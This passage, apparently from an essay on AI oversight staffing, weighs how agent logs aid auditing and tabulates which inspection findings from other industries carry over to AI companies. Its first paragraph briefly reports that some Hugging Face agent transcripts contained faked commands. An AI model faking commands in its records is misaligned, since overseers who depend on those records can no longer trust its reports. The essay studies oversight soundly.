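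AI is easier to oversee than a factory in one respect, because agents leave detailed records. Chan and colleagues point out that agents' logs and written reasoning can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor agents constantly, which employees would be unlikely to accept. But overseers must be able to trust and understand the records. Some of the Hugging Face transcripts contained faked commands, and Chan and colleagues warn that automated research may become harder for people to follow, for example because it uses new mathematics.

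Software can now read so many records that other industries' ratios of inspectors to sites seem to be a poor guide to how many people that task needs. But overseers also interview staff, investigate incidents and argue with managers. Suppose a team of six spends half its time reading and half on this other work. If software took over all the reading, the company would still need three people, and it might need more if the software found problems that the team had been missing.

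### Which findings carry over?

The verdicts in this table are judgements, because nobody has yet tested most of these findings at AI companies.

| Finding from other industries | Does it carry over? | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies take more risks when almost nobody oversees them | Yes | This depends on a company's incentives more than its product | AI companies without outside overseers have no more serious incidents than similar companies with them |
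| Overseers need the authority to make a company act | Yes | Staff at both Silicon Valley Bank's regulator and OpenAI saw warning signs without stopping the activity | AI companies promptly fix serious problems found by evaluators who have no legal powers |
| Overseers who know a company notice more | Weakly | Knowledge of people and procedures lasts, but knowledge of models ages quickly | Evaluators with a year's experience catch many more planted problems than equally skilled newcomers |
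| Overseers should spend time on site | Weakly | They can read most records remotely, but private conversations are easier in person | Remote teams learn about problems as early as teams on site |
| Better targeting can prevent more harm than extra visits | Weakly | AI companies have no common way to count harm | Past incidents prove to be a reliable guide to where later ones happen |
| Larger teams impose heavier penalties | Weakly | The evidence is imprecise even for oil platforms, and most AI evaluators can't impose penalties | An AI regulator sends teams of different sizes at random and gets clearly different results |
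| A single inspection reduces harm for years | No | A company may replace its models and safeguards within months | Improvements after an inspection last through several new models |
| A certain number of inspectors is enough for each site or company | No | The workload depends on the agents, the monitors and the access overseers have | Several AI companies with different systems turn out to need teams of about the same size |
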